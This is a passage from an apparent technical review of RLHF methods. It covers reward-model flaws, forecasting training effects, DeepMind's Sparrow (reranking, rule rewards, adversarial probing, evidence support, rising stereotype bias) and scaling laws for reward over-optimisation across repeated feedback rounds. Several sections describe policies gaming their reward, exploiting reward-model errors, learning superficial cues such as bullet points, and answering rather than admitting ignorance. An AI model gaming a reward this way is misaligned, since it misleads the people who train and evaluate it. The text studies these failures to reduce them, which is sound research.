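Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, have a different weakness. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two with almost equal accuracy on RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B (87.9 per cent) and RRM-32B (88.5 per cent). Each was used to train the same policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

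Lai and colleagues link the collapse to correct verdicts with bad reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went wrong, and the reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but does so because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points. On RewardBench 2, the reasons were unsound for 37 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. When they trained new reward models to get both the verdict and the reason right, the resulting policies improved. The explanation is plausible, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other reasons matched them, so the measure may partly reflect similarity to Gemini.

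The most direct approach is to predict what a particular reward model will do to a particular policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, do this for changes to a reward model. They sample several responses to each request from the current policy and score them with the old and the new reward model. For a feature $f$ of the responses, such as length or the number of headings, the forecast is:

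$$\text{change in }f\approx\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_x(f,\,r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature gained more from the change than other answers to the same request. If the longer answers about bread gained most, the policy should start to write longer answers. The constant $\kappa$ depends on how long and how fast training runs.

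Wang and colleagues fixed their forecasts before 54 training runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which they were consistent across starting policies, and accounted for 82 per cent of the size of the changes after 200 steps. (This leaves out two of the eight altered reward models, which made the length of responses run away.)

Predicting quality was harder. The same method correctly ranked the altered reward models by how much they would widen the gap between the reward model's score and stronger judges' scores, but only over the first 30 steps. By step 200 the order had reversed, although the predicted order held for three ordinary upgrades of the reward model. A forecast based on the current policy's responses can become outdated once the policy has changed enough, so developers would have to repeat the test during training.

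### Should the reward model and the policy share a base model?

One reason Glaese and colleagues built all of Sparrow's models from Chinchilla was to save memory. They left the first 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers unchanged and trained only the last 16. The policy and the reward models could then share one copy of the unchanged layers, which let five 70-billion-parameter models fit in memory together.

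Malik and colleagues found that starting the reward model and the policy from the same model line can also improve the trained policy. They trained two reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, but from different starting models. The one built from Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 69.4 on the benchmark and produced a policy that scored 56.4. The one built from Tulu 3 scored only 60.0 but produced a policy that scored 59.5. Both starting models descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so that shared ancestry was not enough. Only three of the 17 runs paired a reward model from one line with a policy from the other, all three used the same policy, and the cause remains unclear. Malik and colleagues advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

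The drawback is that a reward model inherits leanings from its base model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank responses from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that values carry over too. They had ten leading reward models, built from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built from Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built from Gemma to words about love and relationships. When the same developer trained one of each on the same preference data, the Llama model scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma model scored "Love" highest.

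Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models before any preference training. It persisted when they trained their own reward models from both bases on identical data. One-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation, so the effect on a finished assistant could be small. But if the policy and the reward model come from the same base, the reward model is poorly suited to correct a leaning they share. A developer can keep the training benefit of a shared base and reduce this risk by checking the finished policy with human reviewers or a reward model from another family.

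## How much does the trained policy improve on the prompted baseline?

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. The prompted baseline broke rules roughly three times as often, according to DeepMind's own summary of the project, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the baseline's rate at 20 per cent. By either figure, Sparrow broke rules less than half as often as the baseline.

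Sparrow's answers were also more accurate and better supported. But the finished system combined supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reranking, and reranking also improves the baseline without any training of the policy. How much of the improvement can be credited to training therefore depends on whether the baseline is tested with or without reranking.

### Reranking

For each message from the user, Sparrow's software draws eight replies. Four come straight from the dialogue prompt. For the rest, the policy writes two search queries, the software fetches up to four passages, and the policy answers from them. The reply with the highest combined score goes to the user, so reranking also settles whether the answer comes with evidence. Glaese and colleagues compute the score like this:

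$$R_{\text{rerank}}=\frac{e^{R_{pr}}}{e^{R_{pr}}+e^{\text{AVG}(R_{pr})}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}R_{\text{rule}_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $R_{pr}$ is the preference reward model's score for the reply, $\text{AVG}(R_{pr})$ is its average score on a validation set, and $R_{\text{rule}_i}$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The first factor has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, so it estimates how often a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

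Suppose a user asks what to take for a bad headache. Reply A recommends a drug and a dose, with a source. Reply B suggests asking a pharmacist. A's preference score is 1.2 and B's is 0.5, where the average is 0. Each reply is also scored on three rules, the third of which is against medical advice. A scores 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, and B scores 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97.

Suppose there are 23 rules, the number used to train Sparrow, and that A still scores 0.40 on medical advice, B still scores 0.97, and both score 0.99 on every other rule.

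| Reply | Preference factor | Rule factor, 3 rules | Combined | Rule factor, 23 rules | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (names a drug and dose) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.95 | **0.73** |
| B (suggests a pharmacist) | 0.62 | 0.98 | **0.61** | 0.99 | 0.62 |

B ranks higher with three rules and A ranks higher with 23, although the rule reward model rates A as equally likely to break the rule in both cases. These invented scores illustrate how averaging dilutes a single violation, but they don't show how often this happened in Sparrow.

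The geometric mean gives some protection, because a score of zero on any one rule makes the product zero. In the example with 23 rules, A would lose if its score for medical advice fell below about 0.008. With an ordinary average, A's rule factor would still be 0.95 at a score of zero, and A would win. *FACES* (2026) compared such formulas on emotional support replies, each with five scores. Among the replies that an ordinary average placed in the top quarter, 2.4 per cent were in the bottom quarter on one of two critical scores. The geometric mean placed none of these in the top quarter, but one bad score affects a mean of five scores much more than a mean of 23.

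### Supervised fine-tuning on approved replies

The simplest way to train the policy on human judgements is to have it imitate replies that raters liked. Glaese and colleagues trained it on the replies that raters picked in the comparisons, and on the model's replies from probing conversations in which it broke no rule and which the rater rated at least good.

Fine-tuning on only the winning replies needs no reward model, but it discards a lot of information. The policy is not trained on the losing replies, so it cannot learn what was wrong with them. It also learns to copy a reply that only beat three poor ones as closely as an excellent one. Glaese and colleagues used the fine-tuned model both as a stronger baseline than the prompted model and as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

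### Reinforcement learning on self-generated dialogue

Reinforcement learning uses the same two kinds of score as reranking but combines them differently. The software averages the rule scores, puts that average and the preference score on a common scale, and adds them together:

$$R=\frac{R_{pr}-\mu_{pr}}{\sigma_{pr}}+\frac{\overline{R}_{\text{rule}}-\mu_{\text{rule}}}{\sigma_{\text{rule}}}+\text{rewards for validity and conciseness}$$

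$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running means and standard deviations. Without them, preference scores, which can range over several points, would far outweigh rule scores, which lie between 0 and 1.

The training algorithm, advantage actor-critic, also learns to predict the reward $V(c)$ that the policy can expect for a given conversation $c$. If the policy writes a statement $s$, the update follows:

$$\big(R(s\mid c)-V(c)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s\mid c)$$

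If the expected reward for a question about stale bread is 0.3 and the starch explanation earns 1.1, the update makes that explanation more likely because its reward is 0.8 higher than expected. An answer that earns −0.2 becomes less likely. The KL penalty works against updates that would move the policy far from its starting model.

The policy also writes many of the conversations it trains on. The software keeps a store of unfinished conversations, which at first contains only opening questions and extracts from real dialogues. The software picks one and the policy adds a statement. If the statement is valid and receives at least a minimum reward, the software puts the longer conversation back in the store. For example, the policy might first explain why bread goes stale, later play the user and ask whether freezing is better, and then write a search query about freezing. Each conversation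 can grow to 12 statements. Those the policy writes as the user receive a preference reward but no rule reward.

This trains the policy to answer follow-up questions without paying people to ask them. Bai and colleagues instead trained Anthropic's policies only on single replies to conversations they had already collected. However, the imagined users' questions reflect what the policy tends to write. The minimum reward probably also removes conversations that have gone badly, so the policy gets less training in recovering from its own mistakes.

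The rule reward is an ordinary average, so one serious violation can lower it by the same amount as many trivial doubts. A score of 0.40 on one rule and 0.99 on the other 22 averages 0.96, the same as a score of 0.96 on all of them. Rescaling can give the rule average more weight, but the two cases still get the same reward.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a remedy borrowed from economics, where an extra loaf is worth much more to a starving person than to a well-fed one. They left the helpfulness reward alone and replaced the harmlessness reward $r$ with:

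$$f(r)=\begin{cases}\ln(1+r) & r>0\\ 2r & r\le 0\end{cases}$$

If one reply scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for each, both have a total of 1. After the change, the first scores −1 and the second about 0.9, so training now favours the second.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model each way, using reward models built from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. A larger Gemma model, acting as judge, rated the new policy's reply less harmful in 75 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons that were not ties, and rated the two policies about equally helpful. Their other figures imply that more than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the gain is smaller than the 75 per cent suggests. The experiment also had two rewards to combine, whereas Sparrow had a preference score and 23 rules. *Transforming and Combining Rewards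 for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) derives a similar remedy from probability theory by defining the goal as a response that is good on every property at once.

### What each method costs

Reranking is cheap to set up once the reward models exist, but the developer has to pay for generating eight replies, running two searches and scoring the results for every user message. Reinforcement learning is expensive, but it only has to be run once and adds nothing to the cost of each reply. Supervised fine-tuning is the cheapest kind of training. A developer can combine all three, as DeepMind did, or train a model to imitate its own reranked replies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the second approach through several earlier papers.

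Reranking also has a ceiling. If the policy writes a certain reply with probability $p$, the best of $n$ independent draws can be that reply only if at least one of the draws is:

$$P(\text{reply returned})\le 1-(1-p)^n\le np$$

When the reward models choose the best of eight sampled replies, a reply that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts can reach users at most eight times in a thousand, however highly it scores. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update can build on the last.

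The clearest test of this difference comes from image generation. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used 398 requests to compare a single image from a model trained with reinforcement learning against the best of 16 from the untrained model. For requests that specified where objects should be, people favoured the trained model by 37 points, since the untrained model usually got the layout wrong and left few good images to pick from. For requests that asked for particular numbers of two kinds of object, the best of 16 was ahead by 18 points. Wherever the request did not involve position, 16 images or fewer were enough to match the trained model. If dialogue behaves the same way, reranking should be enough for faults that the prompted model sometimes avoids, and training should matter most for behaviour it rarely produces.

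Sriraman and Block (2026) write in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that reranking remains widely used. Its main weakness, which they also discuss, is that it can pick the reply that best exploits an error in the reward model. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness.

### The contest with two prompted baselines

DeepMind compared each version of Sparrow with both prompted baselines at once, one that always searched and one that never did, to keep raters from habitually favouring replies with or without evidence. The test conversations started from 200 openings, half from a public set of questions asking for simple explanations and half from people DeepMind had told to ask factual questions.

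Reinforcement learning with reranking did best, both in this comparison and under probing. Reranking raised the preference rate of every policy it was applied to, including the prompted one. Both kinds of training reduced rule violations.

Preference rates from three-way comparisons look low to readers used to pairwise ones, because three equally good models would each win a third of the time rather than half. Under the softmax model, a policy that beat each baseline in 60 per cent of pairwise comparisons would win about 43 per cent of three-way comparisons.

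The comparison was also somewhat uneven. One baseline had to search even when the user asked "How are you?", and the other could never show a source. Every version of Sparrow could respond with or without searching. Some of Sparrow's advantage must come from having both options, which a prompted model can have too.

### Support from evidence

Raters judged 78 per cent of Sparrow's answers with evidence to be plausible and supported, compared with 61 per cent for the baseline that always searched. DeepMind emphasised this comparison, but the results for the other versions complicate it. The last column of the table, the product of the first two, is the share of all turns needing evidence on which the user got a supported answer.

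| Version | Gave evidence when needed | Supported and plausible, when given | Supported answer, of all turns needing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, always searches | 100% | 61% | 61% |
| Prompted, chooses when to search | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Fine-tuned, chooses when to search | 84% | 57% | 48% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 87% | 68% | 59% |
| Prompted, best of 8 | 88% | 71% | 62% |
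| Fine-tuned, best of 8 | 91% | 76% | 69% |
| Sparrow (reinforcement learning, best of 8) | 84% | 78% | 66% |

The prompted model with reranking reached 71 per cent, so reranking alone accounts for more than half of the 17-point improvement. The remaining seven points are about as large as the margin of error for samples of this size. Supervised fine-tuning without reranking made the model search more often but support its answers less well.

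On the last measure, Sparrow's lead over the baseline that always searched shrinks to about five points, and the fine-tuned model with reranking does slightly better than Sparrow. This measure slightly understates Sparrow's performance, because some of the turns where it gave no evidence were medical questions that it rightly declined, and raters often agreed afterwards that a source would not have helped.

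The rate also depends on the questions. On a harder test set used for the earlier system GopherCite, a version of Sparrow that always searched reached 54 per cent. GopherCite reached 59 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error, and raters preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63 per cent of the time.

### Were the answers true?

A supported answer can be false, so some of the researchers checked facts themselves. Raters held 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the baseline that never searched, asking factual questions without trying to trick either model. Those researchers then rated each factual reply on a scale from false to true and left out those they were unsure about.

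| | Prompted, never searches | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| True or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| True | 44% | 63% |
| Raters found it trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% |

This is a real improvement, but only Sparrow could search the web, so the check cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of search. The researchers were told to ignore the evidence when judging a reply, but they would have known from its presence which system they were reading. Glaese and colleagues also warn that it is easy to find questions that Sparrow gets wrong.

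### Training on preference alone

Glaese and colleagues trained simpler policies directly from Chinchilla, without evidence or reranking, to see which parts of the method reduced violations. They varied the reward and the conversations each policy had to continue.

Training on the preference reward alone produced a policy that raters much preferred to the baseline, but that also broke rules more often, probably because raters who compare replies tend to reward engagement. For example, a reply that names a drug for a headache looks more helpful than one that sends the user to a pharmacist.

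Adding hostile conversations to the policy's training and adding the rule reward each lowered the violation rate on its own. The hostile conversations came from human probing and from a model prompted to write hostile questions. They helped even when preference was the only reward, presumably because raters also dislike insults and threats, and the policy now trained on situations where these were likely. Using both changes gave the fewest violations, and raters still clearly preferred the resulting policy to the baseline.

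The preference reward model and the rule reward model therefore have different effects, and a developer who collects only preference comparisons may train a policy that people like more but can more easily provoke into breaking rules. It is less certain how far this holds for a full system, because the simpler policies lacked two of Sparrow's main components.

### Five stubborn rules and a rise in bias

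The overall violation rate of 8 per cent is an average over the 18 rules that raters probed. Sparrow was no more resistant than the baselines on the five rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Averaging the rule scores in the reward may have contributed, alongside scarce data and persuasive web pages. A well-sourced answer to a medical question could earn a high preference score while breaking one rule out of 23, as in the headache example, but nobody has tested this.

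On stereotypes, some of Sparrow's behaviour got worse. Glaese and colleagues measured bias by the balance between answers that reinforce a stereotype and answers that go against one:

$$s=2\times\frac{\text{reinforcing}}{\text{reinforcing}+\text{challenging}}-1$$

Winogender tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations in stereotyped ways. A score of 0 means an even balance, and 1 means that every answer reinforces the stereotype. The score rose from 0.06 for the prompted model to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, which means the share of reinforcing answers rose from 53 to 55 per cent.

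The second test, BBQ, includes ambiguous questions that the text does not answer. For example, the text might mention an old man and a young man waiting for a bus, followed by a question about which of them was forgetful. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The average score on these questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Scores increased in 10 of 11 categories, and some of the largest increases were for age, disability and physical appearance.

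For ambiguous questions, the score also takes account of how often the model correctly declines to answer. If $a$ is that share, then:

$$s_{\text{ambiguous}}=(1-a)\,s$$

A model that declines 80 per cent of the time and has an $s$ of 0.25 when it does answer scores 0.05. If it declines only 60 per cent of the time, its score doubles to 0.10, even though its answers lean no further towards the stereotype. Much of Sparrow's increase seems to have happened this way, because reinforcement learning made it less likely to say that it didn't know. Raters who prefer an answer to an admission of ignorance would produce this effect.

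The rule against stereotypes could not have caught this bias, because it applies to answers in a single conversation and the bias only shows up across hundreds of them. A guess that one old man was forgetful may not look like a violation. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar gap in OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but no less biased.

### The baseline as a standard

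A trained model's improvement over the prompted baseline looks larger when the prompt is weak. InstructGPT won 85 per cent of comparisons against plain GPT-3 and 71 per cent against prompted GPT-3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these win rates correspond to score gaps of about 1.73 and 0.90, so the prompt closed almost half of the gap.

Sparrow's builders refined their baseline's prompt but do not report a systematic search for the best one. Later work shows how much a better prompt can help. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) greatly narrowed the gap between base and fine-tuned models with a system prompt and as few as three example answers. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested the same prompt on more models and an established benchmark, and the fine-tuned models still did better in most cases. In *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization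 Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (2024), some base models with prompts improved by an automatic search outperformed versions trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

These results disagree about whether the trained policy beats the prompted baseline, but all three suggest that a single prompt gives an unreliable estimate of how much training helps. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) averages its tests of untrained models over several prompts for this reason. A developer measuring the benefit of training would do better to report results for the strongest prompt found, and to give the baseline as many samples to rerank as the trained policy gets.

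A preference rate also does not show how often the two models are equally good. In a small test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the trained policy won a majority of the human judges' votes in 50.7 per cent of cases, and the model it started from did so in 8.7 per cent. The trained policy clearly did better, but in about two-fifths of cases neither model won a majority.

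The choice of raters is harder to fix. DeepMind's paid raters supplied the judgements used both to train the reward models and to measure success, so answers that suited any habit they shared scored better on both. For example, Sparrow often copies text word for word from its evidence. A copied sentence is always supported by its source, and the preference reward model had learned to predict the same "supported and plausible" judgement that the evaluation used. The researchers' own fact-check is valuable partly because it did not depend on those raters.

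Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the preference for InstructGPT was limited to the contractors who produced its training data. Contractors who had produced none of that data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones did. In a related test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by people whose data they were trained on and 69.6 per cent of those made by other contractors. InstructGPT had therefore not simply learned the quirks of a few individuals. But contractors doing the same job under similar instructions may share tastes that ordinary users lack, and Ouyang and colleagues say that broader groups need further study.

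## What does a new round of data from the improved policy add?

Developers collect a new round of human judgements to update the reward model for the improved policy. The evidence suggests that this works and that early rounds help more than later ones.

### Distribution shift

Under distribution shift, the reward model has to score replies unlike those it was trained on. Suppose the prompted baseline supports its answer with a list of studies in one reply out of a thousand, and raters compare two replies at a time. A set of 44,000 comparisons would then contain about 88 such replies, nearly all of them paired with a plain answer. The expected number of comparisons between two lists is 0.04. The reward model can learn from this data that raters prefer a list to no list, but the data contains almost no evidence about which of two lists is better. If training then makes lists common, most of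 the reward model's scores will depend on how it ranks one list against another.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat model that got a new reward model with each new batch of comparisons, and measures how quickly those reward models went out of date. On batches collected after its training data, a reward model typically picked the preferred reply 55 to 60 per cent of the time in one kind of chat data and 50 to 55 per cent in another. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Once training included a batch from December 2024, accuracy on that batch was 74 per cent for the first kind and 67 per cent for the second, while accuracy on older batches held steady or rose slightly. The batches may also have differed in their raters or instructions, so the changing policy may not explain the whole drop.

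However, a reward model can still work under some distribution shift. Almost all of Anthropic's comparisons came from models with 52 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues also used the resulting reward models to train much smaller policies. Those runs were harder to keep stable, probably because small models write replies unlike the ones in the data. But even policies more than fifty times smaller improved.

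One way to limit the shift is to retrain the reward model while the policy is still training. Ziegler and colleagues did this 19 times in a run of two million training episodes, pausing the run whenever the ratings fell behind schedule. Most later projects have worked in separate rounds, which are easier to organise but let the policy change more between reward model updates.

### How over-optimisation grows

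Measuring over-optimisation with people would take a huge number of ratings, because someone would have to judge the policy at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead simulated the rater with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised a policy against each one.

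The smaller model's score kept rising throughout. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that it followed simple curves when they plotted it against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as constants that depend on the method and the reward model, the gain in gold score is:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

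The square root makes sense because a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. If a model gives two replies a probability of 0.5 each, shifting the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 produces a divergence of 0.020. Shifting them twice as far, to 0.7 and 0.3, produces 0.082, about four times as much. Bai and colleagues had already noticed that their reward model scores rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ for much of training.

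For reranking, the divergence follows from the number of candidates alone. Order the model's possible replies by score, and let $u$ be the share that score below a given reply. Drawing $n$ replies and keeping the best multiplies that reply's probability by $nu^{n-1}$. If no scores tie, this gives:

$$\text{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For the best of 16, the setting Anthropic used most often, this is $2.773-0.938\approx1.84$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so $d$ is about 1.35.

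Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, which are invented values. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2.5$ with a gain of 1.25, and returns to its starting level at $d=5$. Choosing the best of 16 candidates gives a gain of 0.99. Reaching the peak would take about 1,400 candidates, so a developer who reranks a handful of replies is unlikely to go past it. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

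Reinforcement learning can go much further. Bai and colleagues report divergences typically below 100 nats, which allows a $d$ of up to 10. But the two figures are not directly comparable, since reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the reward.

The KL penalty, the usual defence, gave little protection in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Anthropic set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001, so a divergence of 100 nats reduced the reward by only 0.1, and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might have been unnecessary.

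Using four times as much data improved the reward models substantially, while training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger reward models were more robust.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for reply length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

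### Checking one half of the data against the other

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had no gold model, but they found a way to detect over-optimisation without collecting more ratings. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies to raise the score from one reward model and used the other only as a check.

The two scores agreed early in training, and in one run they stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out one, because the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to one half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

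A developer can stop when the scores separate. But agreement between the scores does not prove that the policy is still improving. Both halves of the data came from the same raters judging the same models, so both reward models can make the same mistake and their scores would still agree.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues wanted their reward models to learn from a larger number of excellent replies, so they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, and trained new reward models on the old and new comparisons together. They started each new policy again from the context-distilled model.

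The table shows the three sets of data they collected. They trained the final reward model on all three, and the last column gives its accuracy on comparisons held back from each set.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Same model with reranking, usually best of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
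| RLHF policies, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

Bai and colleagues took the falling accuracy as a good sign. The same reward model scored each set of replies higher than the last, and this improvement made the replies harder to tell apart. The reward model learned distinctions from the later comparisons that it seldom needed for the baseline's replies.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained on all the data to earlier ones trained without the third set. The comparison was not quite fair, because the newer policies had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test for helpfulness. They trained one policy's reward model on the 44,000 comparisons of the context-distilled model's replies, and the other's on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets, so the total was the same. The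 training settings were also identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

This is the best evidence that better replies make comparisons more valuable even when the number of comparisons stays the same. Adding more comparisons of the same kind would probably have achieved less, because Bai and colleagues estimate that doubling the helpfulness data raises a reward model's accuracy by about a percentage point at most.

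The test still leaves some doubt about the cause. A third of the mixture came from reranking, which needs a reward model but no newly trained policy, and the test didn't include a mixture without reranked data. The two policies were also trained on different conversations, because the openings for each came from its own comparison data. And the crowdworkers probably improved over the project, so the newer judgements may also have been better.

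Even with the new data, the reward model's scores were not fully trustworthy. When crowdworkers compared versions of the final policies, the improvement was much smaller than the scores had predicted. Much of the gap came from a difference in the conversations. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the models being tested from beginning to end. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, its prediction came much closer to the crowdworkers' verdict.

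### How long does old feedback stay useful?

Anthropic's mixture worked better than the baseline's data alone, but it still included that data. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that Meta also kept its initial data, about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, throughout its work on the Llama 2 assistant. Meta added about 1.4 million comparisons of its own, from typically weekly rounds in which raters judged newly trained versions of the assistant.

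*Llama 2* (2023) reports that reward models generally became more accurate as the weekly data accumulated, with no sign yet of levelling off. It treats that accuracy as one of the best available indicators of how good the final assistant will be. Later work on reward models, described above, found accuracy to be a less dependable guide. There is still a case for collecting new data regularly, because a reward model that does well on last month's replies may do badly on this month's.

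Some feedback remains useful even for a very different model. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2023) collected more than 14,000 conversations between crowdworkers and chatbots that could search the internet, most of which had about 3 billion parameters. The crowdworkers said whether each reply was good. If it wasn't, they could supply a better search query, point to the relevant search result or write a better answer.

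Meta used these corrections to train BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters. Crowdworkers rated 65 per cent of its replies as good, compared with 43 per cent for OPT-175B, a model of the same size prompted with a few examples. The best 3-billion-parameter model reached 59 per cent. BlenderBot 3 was also trained on other dialogue datasets, so the corrections account for only part of the improvement.

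Corrections probably stay useful for longer than comparisons. A good search query about small dog breeds is good whichever model uses it, but a judgement that one weak answer is slightly better than another is little help in judging the answers of a model that makes neither answer's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also ran a second round of feedback using models trained on the first. Their best system's score for word overlap with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 20.9 to 21.5 on tasks absent from both rounds, with similar gains on familiar tasks. The second round supplied almost twice as many labelled replies as the first, so the gains could come from newer feedback, more feedback, or both.

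### How much could further rounds add?

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. Suppose the policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is:

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

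Splitting the training into $k$ rounds therefore adds $\beta d\ln k$. A second round adds $0.69\beta d$, a third adds $0.41\beta d$, and a fourth adds $0.29\beta d$. Each round helps less than the one before, even under these favourable assumptions.

The extra rounds also correct only one kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to distribution shift. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range of the original data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the scores instead makes the true gain smaller than the predicted one from the start of training, and in this analysis new rounds do not change that.

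The alternative is to collect more comparisons from the original model, and here the returns fall very quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on what such data can achieve. They assume that the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a policy allowed a divergence of $K$, the gain over the original model is at most:

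$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given request. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant reply among those compared. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average. If every reply is relevant, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by 11 per cent.

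Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each to rerank up to 8,192 replies, and recorded the best true score each one reached. In the main test, the predicted formula explained 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in $M$. A formula without the square root fitted almost as well, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact curve. The result implies that a developer should increase the policy's allowed divergence only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

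The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the quality of the replies. A new round doesn't meet that condition, because earlier judgements have already moved the policy towards better replies. A further 15,000 comparisons can therefore do more than the formula implies. Aouad and colleagues leave the theory of this kind of data collection for future work.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

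Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy started as a 410-million-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning. In each round, it generated two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose between them. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on those choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, usually with eight repetitions of each version. One repetition took about 35 hours on a single processor, even with models this small.

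Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. When Wolf and colleagues changed only how they combined the comparisons, and restarted the policy each round, the gold score was still positive at that divergence in the fourth round. The gap between the gold score and the trained reward model's score also narrowed. For most versions, though, the gains became small after three rounds, and every version still showed some over-optimisation.

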